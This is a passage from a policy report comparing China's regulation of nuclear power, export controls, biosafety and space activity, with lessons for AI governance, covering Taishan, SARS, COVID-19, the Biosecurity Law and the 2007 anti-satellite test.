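One of the Chinese reactors of that design, at Taishan in Guangdong, became the regulator's best-known test. In June 2021 CNN reported that the French company Framatome had asked the US government for permission to help with a problem there and warned that the Chinese authorities were raising the limits on radiation outside the plant. The environment ministry denied this two days later. It said about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods had damaged casings, the limit in question concerned gases in the cooling water, and nothing had leaked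 into the environment. In July the French power company EDF, which owned a share of the plant, said it would have shut the reactor down if it were in France. The Chinese operator shut it down a week later, and it stayed off for about a year.

The ministry was probably right that the public faced no danger, and a few leaking rods are a fairly common fault. But it explained the fault only after a foreign news report, and it was the company that announced the shutdown. Outsiders can't tell whether the regulator had pushed for it in private.

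He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, argued more broadly that China was expanding nuclear power too fast for the experience it had. He called its targets "insane" and considered inland plants particularly risky. The worry behind all these criticisms is that the NNSA can enforce rules on a particular plant but has little say over how many plants there will be.

In reply, the government cites the law and the regulator's resources and record. In a 2019 white paper on nuclear safety, it described the NNSA's supervision as independent and pointed out that no Chinese nuclear power station had ever had an event at level 2 or above on the seven-level international scale. IAEA review teams that visited in 2010 and 2016 also judged the regulator effective, but asked for improvements.

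The safety record is some evidence that China's plants are well run, mainly because minor events are common enough to reveal a badly run plant, provided that operators report them honestly. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of disaster. By the time of Fukushima, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and five had suffered serious meltdowns, roughly one for every 2,900 reactor-years. Chinese reactors had run for about 600 reactor-years by 2025. A fleet no safer than the historical average would have had about an 80 per cent chance of running that long without a meltdown.

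### The laws of 2017 and 2025

For its first three decades, the NNSA worked mainly under State Council regulations and a 2003 law on radioactive pollution. The Nuclear Safety Law, which the legislature's standing committee passed on 1 September 2017, gave the regulator a stronger legal basis. The law lists independent supervision among its principles and makes plant operators fully responsible for safety. Operators need permission at each stage, from choosing the site to decommissioning the plant. When the NNSA hires experts to review an application, it must choose an organisation with no interest in the applicant. The law also lets the NNSA keep inspectors at the plants and requires operators and government departments to publish safety information.

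The law also creates two coordinating bodies. One is the emergency committee, which now has a basis in statute. The other is a mechanism for coordinating nuclear safety work among the departments concerned, though the law contains little detail about who runs it. Military facilities remain outside most of these arrangements, and the State Council and the Central Military Commission are to write separate rules for them on the same principles.

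A general law on nuclear energy took even longer. Officials began drafting one in 1984, the year the NNSA was founded, and the legislature passed the Atomic Energy Law on 12 September 2025. It came into force on 15 January 2026. Much of the delay arose because many agencies had a stake in the field, and each had reason to prefer its existing powers to a law that might reassign them. The new law supports fuel production, peaceful uses and research, including research on nuclear fusion. It also covers security and international trade, and it leaves the 2017 law in place.

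So China passed the law restraining the nuclear industry eight years before the law promoting it. The delay did not visibly harm the nuclear companies, which had state money, planners at the NDRC and a place in every five-year plan without a statute. The regulator had much more to gain from a law, because without one it could rely only on regulations that the cabinet could rewrite on its own.

### From ring magnets to the Export Control Law

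The same conflict appeared in exports. For years state companies sold nuclear goods abroad with internal approval from the ministries above them and few published rules. In 1995 a subsidiary of CNNC sold about 5,000 ring magnets, used in centrifuges that enrich uranium, to a laboratory in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. The United States considered sanctions but found no proof that China's leaders had approved the sale. In May 1996 China promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors.

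To keep its promise, China needed a system that could detect future sales. The State Council issued regulations on nuclear exports in 1997 and on dual-use nuclear goods in 1998, and rules on missiles and biological items followed in 2002. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common controls, in 2004. Each set of rules had its own list and mix of reviewing agencies, so an exporter of a specialised valve, for example, might have to work out which rules covered it.

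The Export Control Law, in force since 1 December 2020, put these rules under one framework, and a 2024 regulation replaced the separate dual-use regulations. Exporters of dual-use goods apply to the Ministry of Commerce and must state who will use the goods and for what. The ministry consults other departments as needed and normally has 45 working days to decide. The China Atomic Energy Authority still leads on nuclear exports, and the defence-industry administration and the military handle arms. The law also creates a coordination mechanism above these bodies for major matters, but does not specify its chair. The ministry is therefore the main licensing body for dual-use goods, but it cannot order the military or the nuclear authority to follow its view.

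The purpose of the controls has changed along with their form. Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, writing for a research network funded by the Dutch government, say China built them to stop the spread of weapons and later adapted them to economic conflict, largely in response to American restrictions. They think the controls now serve mainly to deter and coerce, and also to benefit Chinese industry. China's October 2025 controls on rare-earth technology support this reading. Within weeks, Beijing suspended them for a year after a truce with Washington. A government that believed such exports posed a serious danger would be unlikely to trade the controls away so soon.

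The trade ministry has become an active user of export controls because they give the leadership something to bargain with, even though its other work, helping companies sell abroad, might have made it too lenient. So when it blocks an export, including under the AI controls it proposed in October 2026, foreigners cannot easily tell whether it fears misuse or wants leverage.

### Two jobs under one chair

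Zhou's commission and Wen's State Council both wanted more nuclear technology, and both had the rank to make ministries obey. By 2011, however, a separate organisation had the job of finding faults, with its own staff and its own reasons to report them. The State Council could therefore ask someone other than the builders whether the plants were safe, whereas Zhou in the 1960s had to rely on the institutes that were making the weapon.

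This suggests that one leader can be responsible for both speed and restraint if different organisations do the two jobs. The National AI Office in the first CASS draft law would combine them in a single agency, as the Second Ministry once did. Its staff would have to both promote companies and refuse them permits, and their superiors would probably find the promotion easier to measure. Separate agencies do not remove the pressure to favour promotion, as the NNSA's staff numbers suggest, but they make a staff shortage on either side visible.

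The NNSA could hold up a reactor that failed an inspection, but only the State Council could stop the whole programme from growing. It did so only after the meltdowns at Fukushima in neighbouring Japan, even though the research office had issued a warning two months earlier. Leaders who badly want a technology may ignore a good regulator until there is an accident, and with some technologies the first accident could be far worse than Fukushima was for China.

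Cheung thinks that the Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, brings China almost back to the Party-led system of the Cold War. That model is promising for collecting chips, engineers and money, and Jiang wants to go further and revive the 1962 commission itself to overcome the divisions in today's defence industry. Under either arrangement, it is unclear who would tell the chair to stop. If a body like Zhou's took charge of frontier AI, much would depend on whether the people testing the models could report directly to its chair rather than through the office responsible for building them.

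## Biosafety: can a shared mechanism work without an agency of its own?

China has no biological counterpart to the NNSA, its nuclear safety regulator. The National Health Commission (the current name of the health ministry) oversees laboratories that study human diseases, and the agriculture ministry oversees those that study animal diseases. The science ministry has had a say in which high-security laboratories get built, and the army runs its own hospitals and laboratories. Since 2021 a coordination mechanism has linked these bodies, but it issues no licences and employs no inspectors. The draft AI law led by the China University of Political Science and Law would oversee AI through a similar mechanism.

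Most of China's biosafety rules followed an accident, a scandal or an epidemic.

| Shock | Scale | Who took charge | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–03 | More than 5,300 cases and 349 deaths in China | State Council headquarters under Vice-Premier Wu Yi | Regulations on public health emergencies, May 2003 |
| SARS from a Beijing laboratory, 2004 | 11 infections, one death | Health ministry | Laboratory regulation, November 2004 |
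| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Three children | Guangdong investigators, on orders from Beijing | National science ethics committee, approved July 2019 |
| COVID-19, from December 2019 | 50,333 confirmed cases and 3,869 deaths in Wuhan by mid-April 2020 | Party leading group under Premier Li Keqiang | Biosecurity Law, October 2020 |

### SARS and the sealed report

SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. In a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), Yanzhong Huang, a specialist in Chinese health policy, reconstructed how the news travelled. Experts from the health ministry and the province finished a report on the disease on 27 January 2003 and marked it top secret. Nobody authorised to open it was available for three days. The province then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most of their staff were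 on holiday for the Chinese New Year.

Under the state secrets rules, an outbreak was secret until the health ministry or a body it had authorised announced it. Guangdong's health officials therefore could not discuss the disease with other provinces or with Hong Kong. When northern China's first patient entered a military hospital in Beijing on 2 March, its doctors knew very little about the disease.

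The ministry also lacked the rank to find out what was happening in the capital. The army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals and withheld their SARS figures until mid-April. The city government turned down the ministry's help. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had 12 cases. Six days later one of his deputies, Ma Xiaowei, raised the figure to 22 and called it correct. The same day, a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, said he knew of at least 120 cases in three military hospitals, according to a Hoover Institution account.

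The State Council had discussed SARS on 2 April, but this had little effect on lower officials. The response changed after the Politburo Standing Committee met on 17 April and warned against hiding cases. On 20 April Zhang and Beijing's mayor lost their posts. Huang dates Wu Yi's national headquarters to 23 April, but Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2013) dates it to 20 April. Provinces, cities and counties set up their own headquarters, and the State Council sent inspectors to 26 provinces. By the end of May nearly 1,000 officials had reportedly been disciplined. The last two patients left hospital on 16 August.

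The Standing Committee's rank clearly helped, since no one below it could give orders to the army, the city and the ministry together. But pressure from the top also gave local officials a new reason to lie. Huang found that when leaders demanded fewer cases, reported cases soon fell. The government's best remedy was an online system that let hospitals report suspected cases directly to the ministry and to China CDC, the national disease control centre.

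### The virus that left the laboratory

The next outbreak began in the spring of 2004, when SARS escaped from China CDC's National Institute of Virology in Beijing. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, traced the chain of infection. A postgraduate student fell ill on 25 March and infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. The student had been studying a different virus. Investigators concluded that her colleagues had probably treated SARS virus with detergents in a high-security laboratory and then used it in an ordinary one, assuming the virus was dead. Her colleagues had never checked that the treatment worked.

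Doctors took about four weeks to recognise the student's illness. China CDC had not noticed that she was sick, and she travelled home to Anhui province by train, according to *Officials punished for SARS virus leak* (Zhang, 2004). Two other workers from the same laboratory had been ill in February, but antibody tests showed only later that they had also caught SARS.

After the alarm, the authorities quickly closed the institute on 23 April and quarantined 862 contacts in Beijing and Anhui. The virus spread no further. Laboratory workers in Singapore and Taiwan had caught SARS the year before but had not passed it on, so the WHO, the UN's health agency, noted that this would be the first SARS outbreak to start in a laboratory.

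On 1 July the health ministry announced penalties for five senior China CDC officials, including the director, who resigned. The seven experts on the ministry's investigating panel came from a military medical academy, Beijing's disease control centre and China CDC itself. China CDC therefore helped to investigate its own accident, although WHO experts also took part and the findings were critical.

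In November 2004 the State Council issued Decree 424, its regulation on laboratories that handle pathogens. The decree made the health ministry responsible for laboratories concerned with human health, and the veterinary authorities responsible for those concerned with animals. Many of the most worrying viruses infect both humans and animals, so this division was bound to cause problems.

### The gene-edited babies

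In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born from the embryos. The public learned of it from journalists and He's own videos, not from a regulator. The National Health Commission told Guangdong to investigate, and the science ministry ordered the work to stop. In January 2019 the provincial investigators reported that He had used a forged ethics approval and deliberately avoided supervision. A third child with edited genes was born later that year.

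Guidelines from 2003 banned what He Jiankui had done, but they carried no serious penalty. Prosecutors had to charge him with practising medicine illegally, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. A change to the criminal law that took effect in March 2021 made implanting a gene-edited embryo a crime in itself, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

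The leadership responded with a national science and technology ethics committee, which Xi's commission on reform approved in July 2019. It has sections for AI, life sciences and medicine. The committee, now under the Central Science and Technology Commission, gives advice and guidance, while the ethics committees of universities, hospitals and companies do the daily work.

In 2023 the science ministry and nine other bodies, including the military's science and technology commission, issued common rules for those committees. For seven kinds of research, outside experts must check the institution's own review. This helps guard against a friendly or careless committee. It would not necessarily have caught He Jiankui, who presented a forged approval, because the outside check begins only when an institution sends a project for review.

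### The first weeks of COVID-19

COVID-19 tested whether the reporting system built after SARS could get bad news to Beijing. The official account comes mainly from a June 2020 white paper from the State Council's information office. A Wuhan hospital reported unusual pneumonia cases to the local disease control centre on 27 December 2019, and four days later the National Health Commission sent experts to the city. China began regular updates to the WHO on 3 January and shared the virus's genome on 12 January. On 20 January a team led by the lung specialist Zhong Nanshan announced that the virus spread between people, and on 23 January the government closed off Wuhan. This account attributes the delay to honest uncertainty about a new disease.

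This is partly persuasive. Chinese scientists identified the virus within about two weeks of the first reports, whereas in February 2003 China CDC's chief virologist had wrongly blamed SARS on chlamydia, a type of bacteria. Early evidence about how a new virus spreads is also often ambiguous.

Critics fault how officials handled the evidence they had. On 30 December Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat that SARS had returned. On 3 January the police made him sign a reprimand for spreading untrue statements. He died of COVID-19 in February, and a central investigation later found the reprimand improper. According to the Chinese magazine Caixin, gene-sequencing companies had found a SARS-like virus in patients' samples by late December. On 3 January the National Health Commission told laboratories that lacked authorisation to hand over or destroy such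 samples, and to publish nothing about them without permission.

A commission official later defended the destruction of samples as a biosafety measure. The concern was reasonable after the 2004 accident, since ordinary laboratories should not keep a dangerous new virus. But a ban on publishing does not prevent infection. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had the full genome by 5 January and released it on 11 January without permission. The next day the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification".

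Local politics probably also played a part. Wuhan's public count of confirmed cases stayed at 41 from 11 to 16 January, while Hubei's provincial legislature was holding its annual session. Beijing's officials had likewise kept quiet during the national legislature's session in March 2003. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that Wuhan's health officials had kept hospitals from entering cases directly into the online system because they wanted to approve the reports first. The system let hospitals report directly to the central government, but hospital directors still depended on local leaders for budgets and promotions.

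But central officials recognised the danger before they clearly warned the public, so the common explanation that Wuhan hid the outbreak from Beijing is only half right. According to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, told provincial officials in a teleconference on 14 January that this was the most severe challenge since SARS and that the virus might be spreading between people. Ma was the former vice-minister who had vouched for the figure of 22 cases in 2003. The public heard a clear warning six days later. Xi has said that he gave instructions on the outbreak as early as 7 January.

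So the warning did travel upwards, but it was late and incomplete, and it went no further. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, told state television on 27 January that he had needed authorisation to disclose information. He had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but his description fits the law as it stood in 2003 rather well. An international panel set up by the WHO concluded in January 2021 that both local and national authorities in China could have acted more forcefully in January 2020.

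On 25 January 2020, two days after Wuhan was locked down, the Politburo Standing Committee put Li Keqiang in charge of a leading group that ranked above the ministries. A 32-department mechanism under the National Health Commission had started work a few days earlier. As with SARS, the leadership created a body with enough rank only after the disease had spread beyond its first city.

The virus's origin remains disputed. In 2021 a joint WHO-China study called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", a finding that Global Times, a Party newspaper, used to dismiss suspicions about Wuhan's laboratories. The WHO's director-general thought the study had not examined the possibility thoroughly enough. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said that most of the available evidence suggested the virus came from animals, but that China had not supplied the laboratory records needed to rule out an accident.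 A regulator outside the research system could have inspected those records early, though the leadership might not have let it publish what it found.

### What the Biosecurity Law set up

Work on a biosecurity law began before the pandemic, and a first draft reached the legislature's standing committee in October 2019. Qin Tianbao, a law professor at Wuhan University, told CGTN (2021) that COVID-19 sped up its adoption. NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* records that the standing committee adopted it on 17 October 2020 and it took effect on 15 April 2021. In the translation China Daily published as *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), the articles on coordination divide the work as follows.

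| Article | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Decide strategy and major policies, and set up the coordination mechanism | The "central leading body for national security" |
| 11 | Assess the situation, and coordinate and supervise the work | The mechanism: health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs departments and military organs, with an office |
| 12 | Advise on strategy and policy | An expert committee |
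| 11 and 13 | Regulate each field day to day | Ministries and local governments |
| 14–16 | Monitor risks, assess them regularly and share data | The mechanism organises, departments supply the data |
| 17 | Publish major information | The mechanism's members, each in its own field |
| 20 | Review activities that may affect national security | State Council departments |
| 22 | Investigate major outbreaks and trace their source | The mechanism organises |
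| 25–26 | Inspect sites, copy records, seize equipment | Government departments, from the county level up |

The body named in Article 10 is the Central National Security Commission, which Xi chairs. On paper, this addresses the problem of 2003, when a weak ministry had no authority over the army. Military organs now belong to the mechanism, and all its members answer to a superior who can command them. Article 16 requires the "relevant departments" to put their data on a common platform, although it is unclear whether that phrase covers the army's hospitals.

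The mechanism can organise an investigation and make recommendations, but only the ministries and local governments can refuse a permit or close a laboratory. The law does not place the mechanism's office in any particular ministry, although the office's location usually decides whose concerns come first. The list of members is open-ended, so the police and the state security ministry may well take part. Article 10 also requires every province to have its own mechanism.

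The law's clearest gain was a firmer basis for controlling research. The science ministry had issued measures in 2017 that sorted biotechnology research by risk, but the lawyer Zhou Hanshuo explains in *Biosafety Law* that these ranked too low in the legal order to support a permit system. Article 36 now sorts research into high, medium and low risk, and requires the health, agriculture and science ministries to draw up the lists. Under Article 38, only organisations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and they must first get approval or file a record. Individuals may not set up pathogen laboratories.

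### An experiment with Nipah virus

Suppose a Chinese institute wants to grow Nipah, a bat-borne virus that has killed 40 to 75 per cent of known patients, depending on the outbreak. It would start with the National Health Commission's 2023 catalogue of pathogens. The catalogue puts Nipah in class 1, the most dangerous, and requires a level 4 laboratory, the most secure kind, for growing the virus or infecting animals with it. Work on uncultured infectious samples requires level 3. Inactivated material still requires level 2, a precaution that might have prevented the 2004 outbreak.

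Before anyone applies to use it, the laboratory itself has to fit the national plan for such laboratories, pass an environmental assessment and obtain accreditation. If the virus has to cross a provincial border, the institute also needs a transport permit.

Permission for the experiment itself comes under the National Health Commission's *Administrative Measures for the Approval of Laboratory Activities Involving Highly Pathogenic* (2025), in force since 1 July 2025. The application goes through these steps:

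1. The institute's own biosafety committee reviews the plan.
2. The institute sends the provincial health commission its accreditation, staff training certificates, risk assessment, operating procedures and emergency plan.
3. The province has five working days to check that the papers are complete, and then passes them to Beijing.
4. The National Health Commission asks a committee of experts to assess the plan. There is no fixed limit for this stage, but the commission must tell the institute how long it will take.
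5. The commission decides within ten working days of receiving the experts' opinion, and must give reasons if it refuses.

The province could decide by itself on work with a class 2 pathogen in a level 3 laboratory and report to Beijing afterwards. Work on Nipah may face extra requirements. If officials regard a virus as not yet found in China, work on it must serve disease control and take place in a laboratory that the commission chooses.

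Supervision continues after approval. The institute must report significant changes to the staff, the equipment or the experiment. Its own committee and then a national expert committee must assess any new technique before the institute uses it. When the work ends, the institute must destroy the virus or send it to an official collection, and report the results. In a public health emergency, health authorities may shorten the procedure and temporarily assign qualified laboratories.

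Nobody in the coordination mechanism needs to approve any of this, which is probably sensible because a committee of several ministries would judge ventilation systems and training records slowly and without much expertise. However, the National Health Commission has a conflict of interest because it licenses China CDC's laboratories, which are part of the same health system. The builders of China's early nuclear plants approved their own work in a somewhat similar way. The commission is more independent of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

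### Experiments that nobody has to question

The approval system works well for checking whether a laboratory can contain a virus, but not for deciding whether an experiment should take place. Dual-use biological research could help prevent a disease but could also show someone how to cause one. The 2025 measures require a lawful purpose, such as research or diagnosis, and an assessment of the pathogen's dangers. They do not expressly require anyone to consider whether the experiment would make the virus spread more easily, or whether the published results would help an attacker.

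In a 2013 experiment, Chen Hualan's team at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute combined H5N1 bird flu with the human flu virus behind the 2009 pandemic. They made 127 hybrids, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs. Robert May, a former president of Britain's Royal Society, called the work "appallingly irresponsible". Chen's defenders answered that such mixtures could arise in nature and that health authorities needed to know which ones to watch for. The dispute was about whether the knowledge was worth the risk, which cannot be settled by checking a laboratory's containment equipment.

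The science ethics rules only partly fill the gap. They require a second review for seven kinds of research, including making new species with major effects on health or the environment, but the list does not explicitly include experiments that make a known pathogen more dangerous. The risk lists under Article 36 would be a better tool. Two years after the law took effect, Zhao Tianyu and Zhu Min, of the China National Center for Biotechnology Development, were still urging the government to speed up work on them. Huo, Wang and Li (2025), three scholars in Tianjin, also find that the law lags behind gene editing and synthetic biology, which is the design of new biological parts and organisms.

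### Uneven laboratories and overlapping duties

Zhao and Zhu's 2023 review of how China manages its high-security laboratories is the most useful Chinese critique because it describes everyday problems. China has too few specialist inspectors to monitor what laboratories do. Ministries have issued broad rules without the detailed instructions that staff need, and national and industry standards sometimes conflict. Many institutions have no biosafety department and few full-time biosafety staff. The health authorities had chosen six national training centres for their own system, but other systems had not set up comparable training.

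Yuan Zhiming, who ran the level 4 laboratory in Wuhan, had made similar complaints in a 2019 article. He wrote that several high-security laboratories lacked money for routine maintenance and that most had no specialist biosafety managers or engineers. Both critiques come from insiders with a reason to ask for bigger budgets, but they agree on details that embarrassed their own institutions.

Meanwhile the number of laboratories was growing. By April 2021 the science ministry had approved construction of three level 4 laboratories and 88 level 3 ones. In 2016 the NDRC and the science ministry had planned for five to seven level 4 laboratories by 2025, and a level 3 laboratory in every province. As with nuclear power, planners could count new facilities more easily than good inspectors.

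China has addressed some of Zhao and Zhu's complaints. They objected that the official list of human pathogens was nearly twenty years old, and the National Health Commission replaced it a month before their article appeared. They also recommended reversing the order in which China numbers its pathogens, because it runs opposite to the order for laboratories, so that class 1 viruses belong in level 4 laboratories. The new list and the 2025 measures both keep the old numbering.

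The split in responsibility for human and animal health caused a much larger accident in the north-western city of Lanzhou. In July and August 2019 a factory making animal vaccines used expired disinfectant, and its exhaust carried live *Brucella* bacteria, which cause fever and joint pain that can last for years, across the neighbourhood. That November, workers and students at a nearby veterinary institute were among the first to test positive. By September 2020 the authorities had confirmed 3,245 infections, and by the end of November more than 10,000 people had tested positive. The plant came under the rules for animal medicines, but the health authorities were responsible for the people who fell ill. Article 52 of the Biosecurity Law now requires factories that handle pathogens to follow the laboratory rules.

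Officials had tried to coordinate across such divisions before. In 2013 the health ministry called for stricter management of pathogen research in a notice addressed to provincial health departments, sixteen other civilian bodies and an army health office. A 2018 revision of the laboratory regulation required the health and veterinary authorities to exchange figures on their laboratories and the dangerous experiments done in them. It also abolished a separate certificate that laboratories had needed for such experiments, which reduced paperwork but also removed a check.

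### Rules since the pandemic

After COVID-19, the leadership supplemented the coordination mechanism with a new agency. The National Disease Control and Prevention Administration opened in May 2021, a month after the Biosecurity Law took effect, and took over responsibility for China CDC. It ranks below a full ministry and sits under the National Health Commission. It handles epidemics, which are only part of biosafety, but its creation suggests that leaders who had just seen epidemic control fail wanted a permanent organisation responsible for it.

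Later changes moved work between ministries without altering the mechanism. The National People's Congress' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) left the articles on coordination much the same but transferred responsibility for human genetic resources, meaning samples and genetic data from people in China, from the science ministry to the National Health Commission. In May 2026 the commission published draft rules that would put it in charge of permits, inspections and penalties for these resources. A State Council regulation on new biomedical treatments, in force since 1 May 2026, requires the commission's approval before hospitals move a new technique such as gene editing from research into ordinary care.

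China revised the laboratory regulation for a third time in 2024. In November 2025 the health commission of Shandong, an eastern province, issued an inspection guide for level 1 and level 2 laboratories, the less secure kinds. Safety in these laboratories matters because the 2004 infections probably began in an ordinary laboratory. The guide is modest, but it provides the kind of practical detail that Zhao and Zhu found missing.

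The legislature has also tried to make reporting safer. A revised law on infectious diseases, which took effect on 1 September 2025, forbids interference with outbreak reports and protects people who report a suspected outbreak that turns out to be something else. A separate law on public health emergencies took effect on 1 November. These laws protect doctors who tell the authorities, but doctors who tell other doctors are less safe because Article 17 of the Biosecurity Law still forbids spreading false biosecurity information. Li Wenliang had called the disease SARS when it was a close relative of SARS, and local police could again treat such a mistake as a rumour.

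Outsiders can hardly judge the mechanism's work because so little about it is public. It has not yet faced a new epidemic on the scale of COVID-19, and no published case shows it settling a dispute between ministries. Routine control of dangerous experiments works without a biosafety agency, mainly because the health and agriculture authorities can refuse permission within their own fields. The mechanism matters most for problems that cross those fields or that a ministry would prefer to keep quiet, but it depends on its members to report these problems.

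## Space: what happens when military and civilian coordination are separate?

The Biosecurity Law puts the army and the civilian ministries in one coordination mechanism. In the space sector, they mostly follow separate chains of command. The army runs crewed flight and most launch sites under the Central Military Commission, while a civilian agency under the State Council handles science missions, companies and foreign partners. In January 2007 the army destroyed a satellite with a missile, and the foreign ministry took twelve days to confirm it.

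### Who steers Chinese space activity

In 1992 the special commission that had overseen the atomic bomb, then under Premier Li Peng, examined China's plan to send people into space and passed it to the Politburo Standing Committee, which approved it that September. Other large programmes have had their own leading groups. The group for China's first moon probe, formed in 2004, had a civilian chair from the defence-industry commission, but its members included the army's General Armaments Department, which ran the launch sites and tracking stations. Such a group brings the military and civilian chains together for only one project, so it has no reason to discuss a weapons test.

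| Body | Reports to | Work in space |
|---|---|---|
| Defence-industry administration (SASTIND) | Industry ministry | Plans the space industry and licenses civilian launches |
| China National Space Administration (CNSA) | Industry ministry | Civilian missions, foreign cooperation, commercial space |
| China Manned Space Agency | Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission | Crewed flight |
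| Aerospace Force | Central Military Commission | Military satellites, most launch sites |
| China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) | State Council, as owner | Builds rockets, spacecraft and missiles |

Coordination on the civilian side depends largely on one man holding several posts. The Wire China's *Who's Who in China's Space Industry* (2026) lists Shan Zhongde as head of the CNSA, Party secretary of the defence-industry administration, a vice-minister of industry and chairman of the China Atomic Energy Authority. None of these posts lets him give orders to the army. His predecessor in the industry posts, Zhang Kejian, lost them in an anti-corruption sweep, so a single purge can disrupt several offices.

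Military and civilian control of space was less clearly divided in 2007. Hagt testified to the USCC that command over civilian space experiments was split between the State Council, the Central Military Commission and parts of the General Armaments Department. Several military organisations wanted a dedicated space command. The Strategic Support Force, created at the end of 2015, came close to one, and the Aerospace Force took over its space work in 2024. These reforms simplified the military chain of command but did not connect it to the civilian one.

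The Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission, which the Party created in January 2017, was supposed to make that connection at the top. According to the Asia Society's *Technology* (2024), it replaced several leading groups and is directed by Xi Jinping, with the premier, the first secretary of the Party's Secretariat and the executive vice-premier as his deputies. The executive vice-premier also heads its office, where a minister-level official runs the daily work. Since Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission, he could use the fusion commission to settle a dispute between a general and a minister, for example over a private company's access to a military launch site.

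But the commission's purpose is to bring civilian technology into the armed forces. Nothing public suggests that the army has to warn it, or anyone else, before a dangerous test. In 2023 the new Central Science and Technology Commission also took on coordinating military-civil fusion in science and technology, so their roles now overlap.

### The test of January 2007

At about 6 a.m. local time on 12 January 2007, a Chinese missile hit Fengyun-1C, an old Chinese weather satellite. Quam, in *China's Military Space Programs*, calls this the first anti-satellite test in space in more than two decades. Most accounts give the date as 11 January, which it still was in Washington. The missile came from or near the Xichang launch centre in south-western China, which also launched a Chinese moon probe that October.

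The missile released a "kill vehicle", which destroys a target by steering itself into it. Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) reports that the impact happened at an altitude of 865 kilometres and produced 3,536 pieces of debris large enough to track (wider than about 10 centimetres). The air is so thin at that height that many pieces will stay in orbit for decades. Trackers were then following roughly 10,000 objects, so the collision added about a third to the total.

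The army had tested the same system in July 2005, with no known target, and in February 2006, when the interceptor passed near a satellite. American intelligence detected both launches. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2007) criticised Washington for saying nothing about them and then apparently leaking the successful test, and Beijing for not telling anyone that it was firing missiles into space.

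The news came out through amateur satellite watchers. According to IDA's *Chinese Defense, Security and Space Policy*, Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control specialist, noticed them discussing unusual debris and wrote about it on his blog. Mulvenon's *Rogue Warriors?* pieces together what Chinese officials did next.

| Date in 2007 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 January | Lewis writes about the debris, and *Aviation Week* reports the test |
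| 18 January | The White House confirms it |
| 19 January | A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman says he has seen only foreign reports, and a defence ministry official calls them hearsay |
| 20–21 January | The foreign ministry confirms the test to Christopher Hill, a senior American diplomat |
| 23 January | The ministry confirms it publicly and says it threatens no country |
| 8 February | The ministry adds that the test broke no treaty |

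### Who knew?

Bates Gill and Martin Kleiber, then at CSIS, thought the army had probably gone ahead without consulting important parts of the foreign policy bureaucracy. The Space Review's *The Chinese ASAT enigma* quotes their suggestion that "Beijing's right hand may not have known what its left hand was doing". They had no doubt that Hu Jintao, who chaired the Central Military Commission, knew of the programme and supported it, so they were not suggesting that the army had rebelled.

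Chinese diplomats behaved as if they had not been told. Australia's foreign minister said that the Chinese ambassador in Canberra was unaware of the incident. The Jamestown Foundation's *Motives and Implications Behind China's ASAT Test* cites interviews in Beijing that suggest a precedent, in which the navy did not tell the foreign ministry before a nuclear submarine passed through Japanese waters in November 2004. But the denials alone prove little, because a diplomat under orders to say nothing would also claim ignorance.

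The lack of a prepared statement in 2007 is better evidence. When China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, it published a statement the same day proposing a world summit on abolishing nuclear weapons. Zhou Enlai ran both the bomb programme and much of China's foreign policy, so the two were easy to coordinate. In 2007, the officials who could have written such a statement were apparently in a different chain of command from the officers who knew the launch date.

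Other analysts think the leadership knew. Dean Cheng, then at the research organisation CNA, told a forum in Washington that the system works by consensus and that the agencies had probably settled their differences before the first test. Since nobody abroad had protested the earlier launches, he guessed that the January test appeared "somewhere on page 47" of the Politburo Standing Committee's agenda. This was his opinion, and he had no document to support it, but it does explain how leaders could have approved the test without preparing for the reaction.

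Saunders and Lutes (2007), in *China's ASAT Test*, report that some American specialists in a discussion at the National Defense University saw two signs of planning across the government. China's defence white paper of December 2006 had dropped the usual passage on preventing an arms race in space, and China had refused to sign an international code of conduct on ballistic missiles. Mulvenon also read the missing passage as a warning, which he attributed to the army. Neither sign is strong evidence of such planning. The military could have cut the passage for its own reasons, and Premier Wen Jiabao said two months after the test that China's position on the peaceful use of space had not changed.

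If the leaders did know, they may have stayed silent because they expected Washington to do the same. Washington had not protested at the earlier tests, and publicity would draw attention to the weakness of American satellites. Mulvenon considers this possible but calls such a decision a "staggering" misjudgement, since astronomers and satellite watchers would have found the debris anyway. He thinks it most plausible that Hu knew of the programme in general but not the date. American officials quoted in *Who Ordered the Satellite Strike?* (2007) made a similar guess.

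Cheng's reading and that of Gill and Kleiber are compatible if Hu approved a series of tests years earlier and the army then chose a day without telling the diplomats. One expert in the discussion that Saunders and Lutes report described almost exactly this arrangement, in which a few people around the Central Military Commission approve such programmes and the armaments department and its laboratories carry them out. The two groups have few members in common, and neither includes the foreign ministry.

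Mulvenon suggested watching for punishments, which would show that the leaders felt deceived. No punishments became public, and Chen Bingde, who headed the General Armaments Department at the time of the test, became chief of the General Staff later that year. This makes it unlikely that the army had hidden the whole programme from Hu. It doesn't show whether Hu knew the date of the test, because he could have promoted Chen even if he was annoyed at not being told.

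### What the leaders knew about debris

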